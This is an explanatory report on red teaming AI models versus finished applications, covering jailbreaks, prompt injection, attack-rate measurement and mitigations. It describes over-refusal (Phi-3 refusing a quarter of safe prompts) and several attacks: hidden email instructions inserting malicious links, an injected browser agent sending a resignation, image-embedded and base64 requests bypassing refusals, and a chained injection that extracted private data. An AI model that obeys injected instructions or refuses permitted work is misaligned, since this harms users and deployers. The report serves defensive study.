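# Red teaming AI models and AI applications, and the failures that remain after safety mitigations

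## What the two levels of red teaming test

Red teaming an AI system means attacking it, or using it as an ordinary person would, to find out how it fails. Model-level red teaming tests a language model by itself, by sending it text and studying its responses. Application-level red teaming tests a finished product that contains a language model, such as a coding tool or an assistant that reads email. The two levels reveal different failures, some of which remain after developers add safety measures to address them.

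### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red teaming to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, kept the colours in the Cold War simulations it ran for the US government, with red standing for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computing by having independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems to find weaknesses to repair. After 2001 security red teams increasingly tested building security and whether staff could be deceived, as well as software. NIST, the US standards agency, defines the security version in its glossary, under *red team exercise*, as a simulated attempt, under real-world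 conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes.

Microsoft founded an AI Red Team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team at first looked mainly for conventional security holes and for inputs that fool older machine-learning models. Chatbots widened the team's work because they can give dangerous advice or insult someone even when nobody has broken into the system. Testers began to look for harmful content as well as security holes, and to play ordinary users as well as attackers.

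Public use of the term "red teaming" also narrowed. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to make eight language models misbehave, mostly by typing prompts. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, objected that this was closer to stress testing than to red teaming as the security field uses the term, and that it left out threats such as theft of the model or the data it can access. OpenAI had already acknowledged in a footnote to its *GPT-4 System Card* that it used "red team" loosely, to include stress testing and boundary testing, and promised clearer terms. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, adopted a definition that covers all of these uses: "a structured testing effort, often adopting adversarial methods", to find flaws in an AI system, including undesirable behaviour and risks of misuse. Because this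 definition is so broad, readers learn little from a company's statement that it has red teamed its AI unless they also know what the testers were given to test.

### The parts of an email assistant

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it needs other software to open a mailbox. In an assistant that summarises a person's email, an example Bullwinkel and colleagues also use, ordinary software checks the login and fetches the messages from the mail server when the user asks what came in this morning. The application then assembles one long text for the model. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and which Microsoft calls the metaprompt, comes first. It is followed by the conversation so far, any notes the assistant saved from earlier sessions, the fetched emails and the user's question. A filter may scan this text before the model receives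 it. The filter is usually a classifier, a second model that sorts text into categories such as harmless and hateful.

The underlying model, the language model that the application calls, then writes an answer. The answer may include a request to use a tool, such as one that searches older mail or sends a reply. The application's software carries out the request, perhaps after asking the user to confirm. Another filter may check the output before the interface displays it. Bing's chat feature worked in much the same way, but with web pages instead of emails. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the system sent the model the user's prompt, the recent conversation, the metaprompt and the top search results together.

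Model-level red teaming tests the model directly, usually through its API, the interface other software uses to call it. Application-level red teaming tests the finished product from end to end.

| Part | Role in the email assistant | Model-level testing | Application-level testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | Writes summaries, chooses tools | Yes, directly | Yes, through everything around it |
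| System prompt | Tells the model what its job is | Only a stand-in that the tester writes | Yes, the text that ships |
| Filters | Flag harmful requests, suspicious mail or bad output | Only those the model's provider attaches | Yes |
| Retrieved documents | The emails and their attachments | Only text that the tester pastes in | Yes, delivered as real mail |
| Tools | Search the mailbox, send replies | Simulated, if at all | Yes, with their real permissions |
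| Memory | Carries notes from one session to the next | Simulated, if at all | Yes |
| Interface | Shows the summary, asks for confirmation | No | Yes |
| Ordinary software | Handles login, mail connection, file opening | No | Yes |

People most easily overrate a model-level test when it covers the middle rows. A tester can paste in an email with an instruction buried in it and learn whether the model tends to obey. But the tester still doesn't know whether the product's filter would have caught the message, whether the assistant has permission to send anything, or whether the interface would turn an address in the summary into a clickable link.

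### Attacks, and the measures against them

A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is the user. For example, an employee might try to get the email assistant, which is meant for summaries, to write harassing messages.

In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in content that the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make it act against the user's intent. Bullwinkel and colleagues imagine a scammer who sends the user an email with a hidden instruction to put a malicious link into the model's summary. Depending on where it leads, the link might steal data or install malware. Microsoft calls this a cross-prompt injection attack. NIST calls it *indirect* prompt injection, because it also uses "prompt injection" for cases where users themselves override a developer's instructions.

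It is possible because the system prompt, the user's question and a stranger's email all reach the model as a single text. NIST traces many security problems in these applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions, and compares it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a visitor types text into a form and the database executes it as a command.

Many failures happen without an attacker. For example, the assistant may invent a deadline or drop the "not" from a sentence about a payment. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that harmful content is worse when a user encounters it by accident than when a user deliberately elicits it, and they criticize most safety research for assuming hostile intent.

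The usual score for attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or of test scenarios in which the attack works. The two rates can differ widely. Suppose a red team writes 100 scenarios for the email assistant, tries each one ten times and succeeds in 50 of the 1,000 attempts. The rate per attempt is 5 percent, but the rate per scenario is 50 percent if each success falls in a different scenario and 5 percent if five scenarios account for all of them. An attacker who can keep sending emails also has a better chance of succeeding at least once than the rate per attempt. If each attempt works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is about 64 percent for a 5 percent rate and 20 emails.

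Rates also depend on how hard the tester tried, including whether the attacks came from a fixed list or were adaptive, meaning that the attacker revised them in response to the defence. They also depend on the surface, which is the setting in which the model acts, such as coding, web browsing or operating a desktop. A low rate on one surface does not guarantee a low rate on another.

Mitigations, the measures taken against these problems, come at the same two levels as the testing. Developers train model-level mitigations into the model itself. For GPT-4, OpenAI had people rank alternative answers and trained the model towards the preferred ones, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It also used a separate GPT-4 classifier with a written rubric to reward the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 responded to requests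 for disallowed content 82 percent less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, but in the same document it calls models trained on human feedback "still quite brittle".

Application-level mitigations are added around the model and include filters, system prompts, limits on permissions, and confirmation steps before the assistant sends a reply. Bing had classifiers, a metaprompt, a required login, and a cap on conversation length. Training affects every product built on the model, while a filter protects only the product that has it. But training cannot account for every setting. OpenAI gives the example of "I will kill you", which is out of place in a chatbot for children but may be acceptable in a story.

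### GPT-4, Bing and the two levels

The distinction between the two levels grew out of the launch of GPT-4. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and began recruiting outside specialists to probe it that same month. It eventually recruited more than 50, in fields from chemistry to law. They first tested early versions, including GPT-4-early, which could follow instructions but had minimal safety mitigations, and later tested versions closer to the one OpenAI released.

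In the late summer of 2022, Microsoft, which was building a new Bing on GPT-4, red teamed the model with OpenAI to see how it behaved without added safeguards. The testers tried to get the model to produce harmful responses, find ways people might misuse it, and learn what it could and could not do. OpenAI used the results to develop the model further, and Microsoft used them in its first plans for mitigations in Bing.

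The product was then tested separately. Before the limited preview in February 2023, a multidisciplinary team ran what Microsoft describes as numerous rounds of application-level red teaming on Bing's new features, while other testers, who were not asked to attack the product, looked for ordinary shortcomings. The two levels of testing overlapped. OpenAI was still red teaming the launch version of GPT-4 on 10 March, when members of the public had already been chatting with Bing for weeks.

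In August 2023, Microsoft generalized from this history, writing that red teaming can test either a model, such as GPT-4, or an application, such as Security Copilot, which calls GPT-4 behind the scenes. Red teaming the model shows early on how people could misuse it and what its limits are. This helps the developer improve the next version and helps others judge which applications the model suits. Red teaming an application tests the whole system, including the model. For Bing, this covered the entire search experience, including safety mechanisms that belonged to Bing rather than GPT-4.

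The division between models and applications is still in use. Bullwinkel and colleagues sort the more than 100 products that Microsoft's team had tested by October 2024 into "models" and "systems". Microsoft (2025) sells tooling that runs automated attacks on models or on agents, which are applications that carry out tasks with tools. Majumdar and colleagues want system-level red teaming to cover more than the finished application. It would start when a system such as an email assistant is first proposed, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and continue until the system is retired.

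The term "base model" causes confusion because it is used in two senses. Microsoft uses it for the model underneath an application, which would be clearer as "underlying model". Most researchers use it for a model that has only been pre-trained. Such a model has learned to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, but the developer has not yet taught it to follow instructions and refuse some of them. NIST's diagram of the training process uses "base model" in this second sense, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) likewise distinguishes the "pre-trained base GPT-4 model" from the version trained on human feedback. OpenAI left the pre-trained model out of its safety comparisons because its outside experts found that model hard to use effectively. Microsoft, however, reports having red teamed "the base GPT-4 model" before it developed Bing Chat. The two accounts are consistent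 if Microsoft meant an early version that already followed instructions, which seems likely.

### Before and after mitigations

Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* gives customers of its Azure cloud service a procedure for testing the models they rent and the applications they build on them. Testers start with the model, through its API, to learn what kinds of harm to expect. They then test the application, preferably through the same interface that customers will use. They test each before and after the mitigations are in place, which makes four combinations, shown here for the email assistant.

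| | Before mitigations | After mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| **Underlying model** | The model with as few safety measures as the tester can obtain. Will it write a convincing scam email on request? | The model with its safety training and the provider's default filters. Which requests still get through, and which of them matter for an email product? |
| **Application** | The assistant in working order, with its own filters, permission limits and confirmation steps off. What can a hostile email make it do? | The assistant as customers will get it, with everything on. What can a hostile email, or an ordinary one, still make it do? |

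A residual failure is one that testers can still produce in the bottom-right cell, when all the planned mitigations are on. For example, a hostile email might get a bad link into the summary while the filters are off. That is a finding, but it is a residual failure only if the testers can devise a version of the email that still works with the filters on. The bottom-right cell can also contain failures that are missing from the cell to its left, because mitigations can cause new ones. A filter tuned to catch threats, for instance, may hide a message in which a frightened relative quotes a threat.

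Most companies can do little of the testing in the top-left cell, because the model they rent includes safety training they cannot switch off. Microsoft could see GPT-4 without added safeguards in 2022 because it was working with the developer. An ordinary Azure customer can test the model only with the provider's safety system already attached, so the line between the columns falls in a different place for different teams. Partly for this reason, Microsoft asks testers to state which endpoint (point of access to the model or product) they used, and to consider repeating on the live product any test they ran elsewhere.

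The label "residual" also describes a failure in one version of a product, because a later version may remove that failure and introduce another. Developers often change system prompts, sometimes in response to user feedback. Each change alters how the model responds, and according to Microsoft's *What is AI red teaming?*, only a new round of testing can reveal how.

### Finding a failure and measuring it

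If the red team finds an email that makes the finished assistant insert a bad link, it has shown that the failure is possible, but not how often it happens. Microsoft warns in the Azure guide against treating single examples as a measure of how widespread a harm is.

Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same input can cause a failure on one run and not on the next. A conventional security flaw generally behaves the same way each time, and an engineer can explain it and judge how serious it is. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that when a model gives a harmful answer, testers may not know how likely the prompt is to work again, why it worked, or which other prompts would also work, and that people may disagree over whether the answer was harmful.

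Selection also affects the results, because red teamers look for failures and keep the ones they find. If they try 200 hostile emails and three succeed, the 1.5 percent success rate is little help in estimating how often the mail that customers receive would cause a failure. OpenAI states that it picked the examples in its system card to illustrate particular risks.

Measurement therefore needs its own method. For Bing, specialists wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harmful content. A program then played the user in large numbers of these conversations with Bing. GPT-4 labelled the results using guidelines that Microsoft had adapted from those of its expert linguists and revised until GPT-4's labels largely agreed with human ones. This gave Microsoft a figure it could recompute whenever it changed the product. Such a figure covers only the harms that somebody thought to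 write templates for, so Microsoft advises an initial round of manual red teaming before any systematic measurement.

An assistant that passes every test may still fail in use. If 300 independent trials, drawn at random from the emails an assistant actually handles, produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, an assistant that reads a million emails a day would fail on 10,000 of them. This calculation holds only if nobody is choosing emails to make the assistant fail.

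## The case for testing the model first

A company that builds an email assistant usually rents or downloads a language model that many other companies also use, rather than training its own, and its product inherits that model's weaknesses. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, warns that when a large share of applications rely on a few models, one unresolved flaw can make many products fail together.

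The main argument for testing the model first is that many products depend on the same model. If a hundred products use a model that tends to obey instructions hidden in emails, the developer could retrain the model once instead of a hundred teams each building a filter. Tse and colleagues point out that a company that hosts the model on its own servers can then deliver the fix to everyone who uses it. Model tests also come early, while the developer can still change the training. The argument is about where to begin, since Microsoft and OpenAI both rely on model tests and also test finished products.

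The agent in OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser reads web pages and clicks on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how an automated attacker, itself a language model, found a new class of prompt injections against this agent. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. In December 2025, OpenAI addressed the problem by training a new version of the agent's model against these attacks and rolling it out to all Atlas users.

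This example supports retraining as a repair more strongly than it supports testing the model on its own. The attacker targeted a browser agent, and some of its attacks exposed gaps in monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. The new version was also specific to the browser agent, and a repair reaches every application only when the developer puts it into the model those applications share.

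### What the model is able to do

Tests of the model also show which attacks are worth trying. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A large model may be able to decode harmful instructions written in base64 and act on them. A smaller model, which they call "capability constrained", may not be able to decode them at all, so testing it with encoded requests would probably waste time. Similarly, a model with only rudimentary knowledge of chemical weapons cannot help an attacker much, so its testers may be able to skip that risk.

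Abilities that make a model useful can also make it easier to attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 family, a set of small language models released in 2024, generally followed instructions better, and suggest this may also make them easier to jailbreak. In the published figures, the larger models were not clearly easier to jailbreak. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) reports that in an automated jailbreak test, 12.3 percent of the smallest model's responses were at least slightly harmful, compared with 10.7 percent for the middle model and 11.1 percent for the largest. All three had already gone through safety training, which may have hidden a difference.

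A capability constraint can also disappear. If the maker of the email assistant switches to a larger model, or gives the small one a tool that decodes files, encoded attacks may start to work.

Sometimes a model gains an ability that its safety training does not cover. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a test of a vision language model, which takes an image and some text and answers in text. The testers used the model's API to request content that could help someone break the law. The model usually refused when they typed the request, but it often complied when they placed the instructions in the image as text. The testers attributed this to insufficient safety training. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report success rates.

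This finding strongly supports testing the model itself, because every application that passes users' pictures to that model could inherit the weakness. A filter that scans only typed text would miss the weakness. A team testing a text-only product would have no reason to look for it, but adding picture uploads later could expose the product to it.

### Testing and retraining in rounds

Finding a weakness in a model helps only if the developer can train it away without causing others. Haider and colleagues describe in unusual detail how Microsoft attempted this with Phi-3, although the example is now mainly of historical interest. They call the process a "break-fix" cycle. The training team assembled examples of safe behaviour and retrained the models, first with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, and then with direct preference optimization, in which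 it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The team used benchmarks to choose the most promising versions and passed them to Microsoft's AI Red Team, which worked independently of the trainers. The red team's findings went into new training data, and the cycle started again.

The red team played two kinds of attacker. The low-skilled one asked directly for harmful content, while the intermediate one used encodings, published jailbreaks and conversations that escalated gradually. Each tried single messages and conversations of five or eight turns. Software ran much of the testing, with GPT-4 playing the low-skilled attacker in conversations. People checked the scores.

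After several rounds, the models produced 75 percent less harmful content on average across the categories tested. Haider and colleagues give figures only for before and after the whole process, so readers cannot tell whether the last round achieved as much as the first. They measured the drop on prompts from the same red team whose findings had guided the retraining, so the 75 percent may overstate the protection against attacks that the team had not tried.

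The retrained models also refused safe prompts too often. On a public test of 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, the middle-sized Phi-3 model refused 96.5 percent of the unsafe prompts but also 26.4 percent of the safe ones. Meta's Llama 3, a model of similar size, refused 81.5 percent of the unsafe prompts and 2.4 percent of the safe ones. Some attacks also still worked. A later model, Phi-3.5-MoE, typically refused direct requests and resisted well-known jailbreaks when the red team tested it in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. But role-play over several turns got it to produce sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages.

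By 2026 OpenAI had automated both halves of the cycle. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacking model that trains alongside the models it attacks. In each exercise, a program picks a simulated task and a place where outside content enters it, such as a file or a search result. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on the defending model and revises it based on the response. The attacker earns a reward if its final attack causes a genuine failure. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its task, so it gains little by refusing everything. Both models then update and the exercise repeats. OpenAI used the finished attacker to generate training material for GPT-5.6, its newest model in July 2026.

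OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's announcement of the system, compares successive model versions, which the Phi-3 work does not. GPT-Red's success rate fell with each new model release. One class of attack, in which injected text imitates the model's own reasoning, worked more than 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the attacker writes to the model as its user, still succeeded 0.05 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

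That last figure comes from the same attacker that helped to train the model, although OpenAI ran the test in settings kept out of the training. A stronger set of injections succeeded more often, about 3.8 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. At that rate, an attacker would have a 54 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries. Wallace and colleagues write that "robustness remains far from solved".

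*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, which is whether retraining helps against attacks that were not used in training. Its system attacks a model with three automated methods, then tries different ways of training the model on the attacks that succeeded. It keeps a new version only if the model is safer, still follows instructions and has not begun refusing many harmless requests. The researchers then tested the results with X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over several turns and was not used in the training. Its average success rate across four models fell from 86.01 to 31.45 percent. Against the leading commercial and open models tested for comparison, its success rate ranged from 56.69 to 84.85 percent. This is better evidence than the Phi-3 figure that training on one set of attacks helps against others, but an attack that works almost a third of the time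 is still a serious problem.

### When anyone can download the model

The case for testing the model is stronger when a developer publishes its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without the developer's filters, login or monitoring. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes such external safeguards as trivial for these users to disable. Testing one finished application therefore reveals little about what a determined attacker could do with the model, because the attacker does not need to use the application.

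Safety training can also be removed. People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that enough further training can undo the safeguards of any model. Tse and colleagues note that even fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally erode them. Testing whether an open-weight model refuses harmful requests is therefore of limited use. The more useful test measures what the model can do once its refusals are gone.

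*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports such a test on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. The researchers fine-tuned it for harmful use to estimate the most a malicious user could get from it. Its performance improved, especially in biology, but on average stayed below that of o3, a model whose weights OpenAI had not released. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add some biological risk without significantly advancing what the best models could already do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats such fine-tuning as necessary for any worst-case assessment, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

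Refusal tests probably become more misleading as models grow. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* compares models from two open families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with and without their safeguards, at sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Removing the safeguards exposed more dangerous capability in the larger models.

Open release also weakens the argument that one repair reaches everybody. The developer can publish a better version, but people who have downloaded the old one may keep it. The largest gpt-oss model gets more than three million downloads a month, and OpenAI cannot recall the copies. Attackers may also use an open model to look for weaknesses in similar closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Testing before release is therefore more valuable, and so are repairs that are hard to reverse, such as filtering the original training data, which only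 the model's developer can do and only before training. In one experiment cited by *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning that material as safety measures added later did.

### Testing duties in the EU

European law places testing duties directly on model developers. The EU's AI Act has special obligations for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. A voluntary code of practice sets out a way to meet those obligations. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter concerns only a small number of providers. The experts who led the drafting assumed between 5 and 15.

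The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires providers who sign it to evaluate a model before putting it on the market. The evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and red teaming is among the suggested methods. If a provider relies on safety measures to justify a release, it must check that they withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning. Evaluators should have suitable access, including to the version with the fewest safety measures, and the chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. In most cases, outside evaluators must also test the model.

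The chapter applies to models, not AI systems, but providers must still consider the systems around a model as far as they can reasonably foresee them. They must test the model with tools and supporting software equivalent to those it is likely to have in use. They identify these from the integrations they are planning or considering, and from those they know of for similar models unless they can rule out a similar use. A provider that expects its model to run email assistants would need to test it with something like a mailbox. If the provider sells such an assistant itself, it must also monitor the model inside that product after release.

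These duties concern large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, so they would not normally cover a bad link in one company's email summary. A company that only calls someone else's model has no duties under this chapter.

### Uses that do not exist yet

The main objection to testing the model first is that testers must guess what people will build with it. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that capabilities alone cannot show how much harm a model will do. The same model might help a novelist and summarise patients' medical records, and an invented detail matters far more in a medical record. Haider and colleagues say they did not evaluate Phi-3 for every possible use, and they leave developers to test their own. Failure rates can also differ between the interfaces through which people use a model. Some critics go further and deny that safety is a property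 of models.

Defenders of model tests can reply that many findings require little guessing about how the model will be used. Testers can learn before the model has any customers whether it can read an encoding, or whether it refuses a typed request but complies when the same words appear in a picture. Where the use matters, testers can simulate likely uses, as the European code requires.

OpenAI's results give this reply some support. In one test, GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 in prompt-injection scenarios whose settings and goals differed from those it had trained on. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84 percent of the scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human red teamers. OpenAI also had it attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy, then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the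 price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

So an attacker trained on simulated tasks can find failures in applications it was not trained on. Finding a failure is easier than showing that a model will be safe in those applications, because the attacker needs to succeed only once. The vending-machine test also depended on a close copy of the application, and a model's developer will not have one for a product that a customer hasn't designed yet.

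The defenders also argue that a wrong guess about future uses is easier to correct than a late start. A developer that guesses wrongly can test again when the real application appears. If it doesn't start testing until then, many products may already depend on the model, and if the weights are public, it can no longer withdraw them.

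## The case for testing the whole application

A language model usually receives no information about what people will do with its answer. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue from this that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. They made the argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil.

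The first example is phishing. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a link. It can be worded like an ordinary office email because the malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never receives. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write all emails. Disinformation raises the same difficulty, since a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards.

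Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of malicious sites. They still want models to refuse to produce content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. A reply from May 2024, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, differs mostly in emphasis. It accepts that some safety measures belong in the surrounding system but objects to blanket statements that rule out either the model or the system as a place for them.

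The essay does not fully make the case for testing applications. It deals mainly with deliberate misuse, and people testing a finished email-writing product would not see the scammer's web page either. Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection, but testing the product probably helps most with those failures, because the harm depends on what the product can do and what its users trust it with. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, gives the example of invented information. A general-purpose model might make up a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot might make up a refund policy, and a more autonomous agent might pay out the wrong refund.

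Safety engineers in other fields already work this way. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that these engineers assess a self-driving car for the road layouts and speed limits it will meet, whereas safety work on the most advanced language models typically looks at dangers that do not depend on a particular application.

### What red teams spend their time on

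Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming has narrowed to models. They want red teams to examine a system from its first proposal to its retirement, and they want system-level and model-level work to inform each other. Testers should use what the company knows about the product's setting to choose attacks on the model, and the company should reassess the product when a new weakness appears in the model.

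Their paper argues for this view without counting how companies divide their testing. Singapore AISI agrees that much evaluation research has concentrated on models, but about three-quarters of the products Microsoft's red team had tested since 2021 were systems of some kind. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45 percent were apps and features, 16 percent plugins, 15 percent copilots (Microsoft's name for its AI assistants) and 24 percent models. Microsoft sells many applications, so its figures are weak evidence about companies that mainly sell access to a model.

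Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found that simple attacks often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. Gradient-based attacks, which much academic research relies on, calculate how small changes to an input would alter a model's output. They take a lot of computing power and typically need full access to the model, which most commercial products do not give. The team's most effective attacks often combined several techniques against different weaknesses in the same system.

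In one operation, the testers first used prompt injections to learn which internal functions an application had. They then used a hidden instruction to get it to write a script that called those functions, and finally they ran the script and extracted users' private data. A test of the model might have shown that it would follow the injected instructions, but only a test of the application could show that the script would run there and reach private data.

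Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that attacks developed on a model alone may not work on a finished product, because two applications built on the same model can have very different weaknesses. They also warn that testers who ignore filters, databases and cloud services will probably miss flaws attackers could use. Both warnings come from long experience, but the team has not published success rates to show how often either problem arises.

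### An outdated video component

Some failures have nothing to do with the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an AI video-processing application that was vulnerable to server-side request forgery, a long-known attack in which someone gets a company's server to send requests on their behalf. Because the server is inside the company's network, its requests may reach systems that outsiders cannot.

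The faulty part was an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video. An attacker who uploaded a malicious file could potentially have reached internal resources and gained privileges in the system. The application's team updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment with no network access, which should limit the damage if someone finds a similar flaw in it.

A conventional security test could have found this flaw without any expertise in AI. Sending prompts to the underlying model could not have revealed it, and retraining or replacing the model would not have removed it. The case is a reason for AI red teams to test ordinary software too, or at least to make sure that another team does. Microsoft lists other familiar problems that discussions of AI security often overlook, including passwords left in source code and poor error handling.

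### Encrypted replies that gave away their contents

A second failure came from the way AI assistants send their replies. Most stream a reply, sending each token (a word or part of a word) as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides each token's text but not the size of the message that carries it. Someone watching the traffic, such as another person on a café's wireless network, may therefore be able to work out how many characters each token contains. Security researchers call this kind of indirect leak a side channel.

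Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, trained a language model to guess the text of a reply from its token lengths. On GPT-4 replies, the model inferred the topic of 53 percent of opening segments (roughly, first sentences) and closely reconstructed 27 percent. For whole replies, the figures were 38 percent and 9 percent. Openings are easier to guess because assistants tend to begin with stock phrases.

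The amount that leaked depended on how OpenAI delivered GPT-4. Under the best conditions for the attacker, Weiss and colleagues inferred the topic of 53 percent of opening segments from assistants in OpenAI's marketplace, 38 percent from ChatGPT in a browser, and 18 percent from OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs. A tester who used only the API would have seen the least exposed of the three services, and would have had to examine the network traffic to find the leak, because the model's answers looked normal.

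The fault was in the streaming, so the fix had to change how services send replies. Weiss and colleagues suggested adding random padding to each message, sending tokens in larger groups, or sending the reply only when it is complete. Padding uses more bandwidth, and the other two measures make the assistant feel slower. They report that all but four of the vendors they contacted had patched their systems within a month.

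Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* describes one such repair. The company, which runs network services, added a field of random length to every streamed message. It made a similar change to a service that relays traffic between customers and other companies' models, so it could also protect replies from models it did not run. Cloudflare had reproduced the researchers' examples but found that the attack's accuracy "varied immensely" with other replies and models, so the headline figures may overstate what an attacker could achieve against an arbitrary service.

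Later work showed that token lengths were only part of the problem. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to recognise questions about the legality of money laundering from the sizes and timing of encrypted messages. They tested 28 models and projected the results to traffic in which only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned that topic. For 17 of the models, a classifier could pick out a fifth of the relevant conversations without any false alarms. These projections are based on a much smaller test, and real traffic is messier.

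The results also differed between companies hosting the same model. When OpenAI hosted GPT-4o mini, the classifier could find that fifth of the money-laundering conversations with no false alarms, but when Microsoft hosted it, only 1.5 percent of the conversations the classifier flagged would have been about money laundering. This suggests the hosting made the difference, although DeepSeek's R1 was equally exposed on the company's own service and on Microsoft's.

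Padding, grouping tokens and sending dummy messages each reduced the leak, but none stopped it completely. On Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, padding lowered the classifier's score from 97.5 to 92.9 percent, where 100 percent is perfect. McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably removes the practical risk from current attack techniques but may not withstand better ones. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI deployed defences, according to iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics*.

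### Seventeen applications in Singapore

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot tested applications that organisations had already released or intended to release. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the pilot in February 2025. It brought together 17 organisations that had built or deployed an application and 16 specialist testing firms. Each application had to use at least one language or multimodal model, and an outside firm had to test the application, not just the underlying model (AI Verify Foundation, *Assurance Pilot Main Report*, 2025).

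Sixteen of the applications were live, although seven of these were in beta or open only to selected users. They included a hospital tool for summarising medical reports, a bank's email generator and an airport's chatbot. In 12 of the 17 cases, a person was involved in the application's normal workflow.

The organisations first chose the risks that mattered to them. Most were concerned about inaccurate or incomplete answers, many also worried about harmful content and breaking their industry's rules, and fewer were concerned about security. Changi General Hospital wanted to know whether its tool would extract the wrong facts from a patient's report or recommend the wrong follow-up. Changi Airport measured how often its chatbot refused questions it was supposed to answer. Testers can score these refusals only if they know what the airport wants the chatbot to do and which documents the chatbot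 can consult.

This need for local knowledge also shaped the tests. Testers simulated unusual situations for ten applications, used application-specific data for nine, and red teamed seven. They used standard benchmarks for only five, mostly to check general risks such as toxic content. Several testers invented realistic data because the organisations had few past examples to give them. The AI Verify Foundation concluded that choosing the tests and interpreting the results was harder than running the tests and computing numbers.

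A customer-service chatbot for public agencies and utilities in Malaysia shows why developers should test the whole application. Its developer, Fourtitude, worried that the chatbot might produce content that offended religious, cultural or racial sensitivities. According to the AI Verify Foundation, Fourtitude and the testing firm Dynamo AI did further testing in a follow-up programme and reported that developers cannot simply copy filters from one setting to another. IMDA has since drawn on the pilot for its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines.

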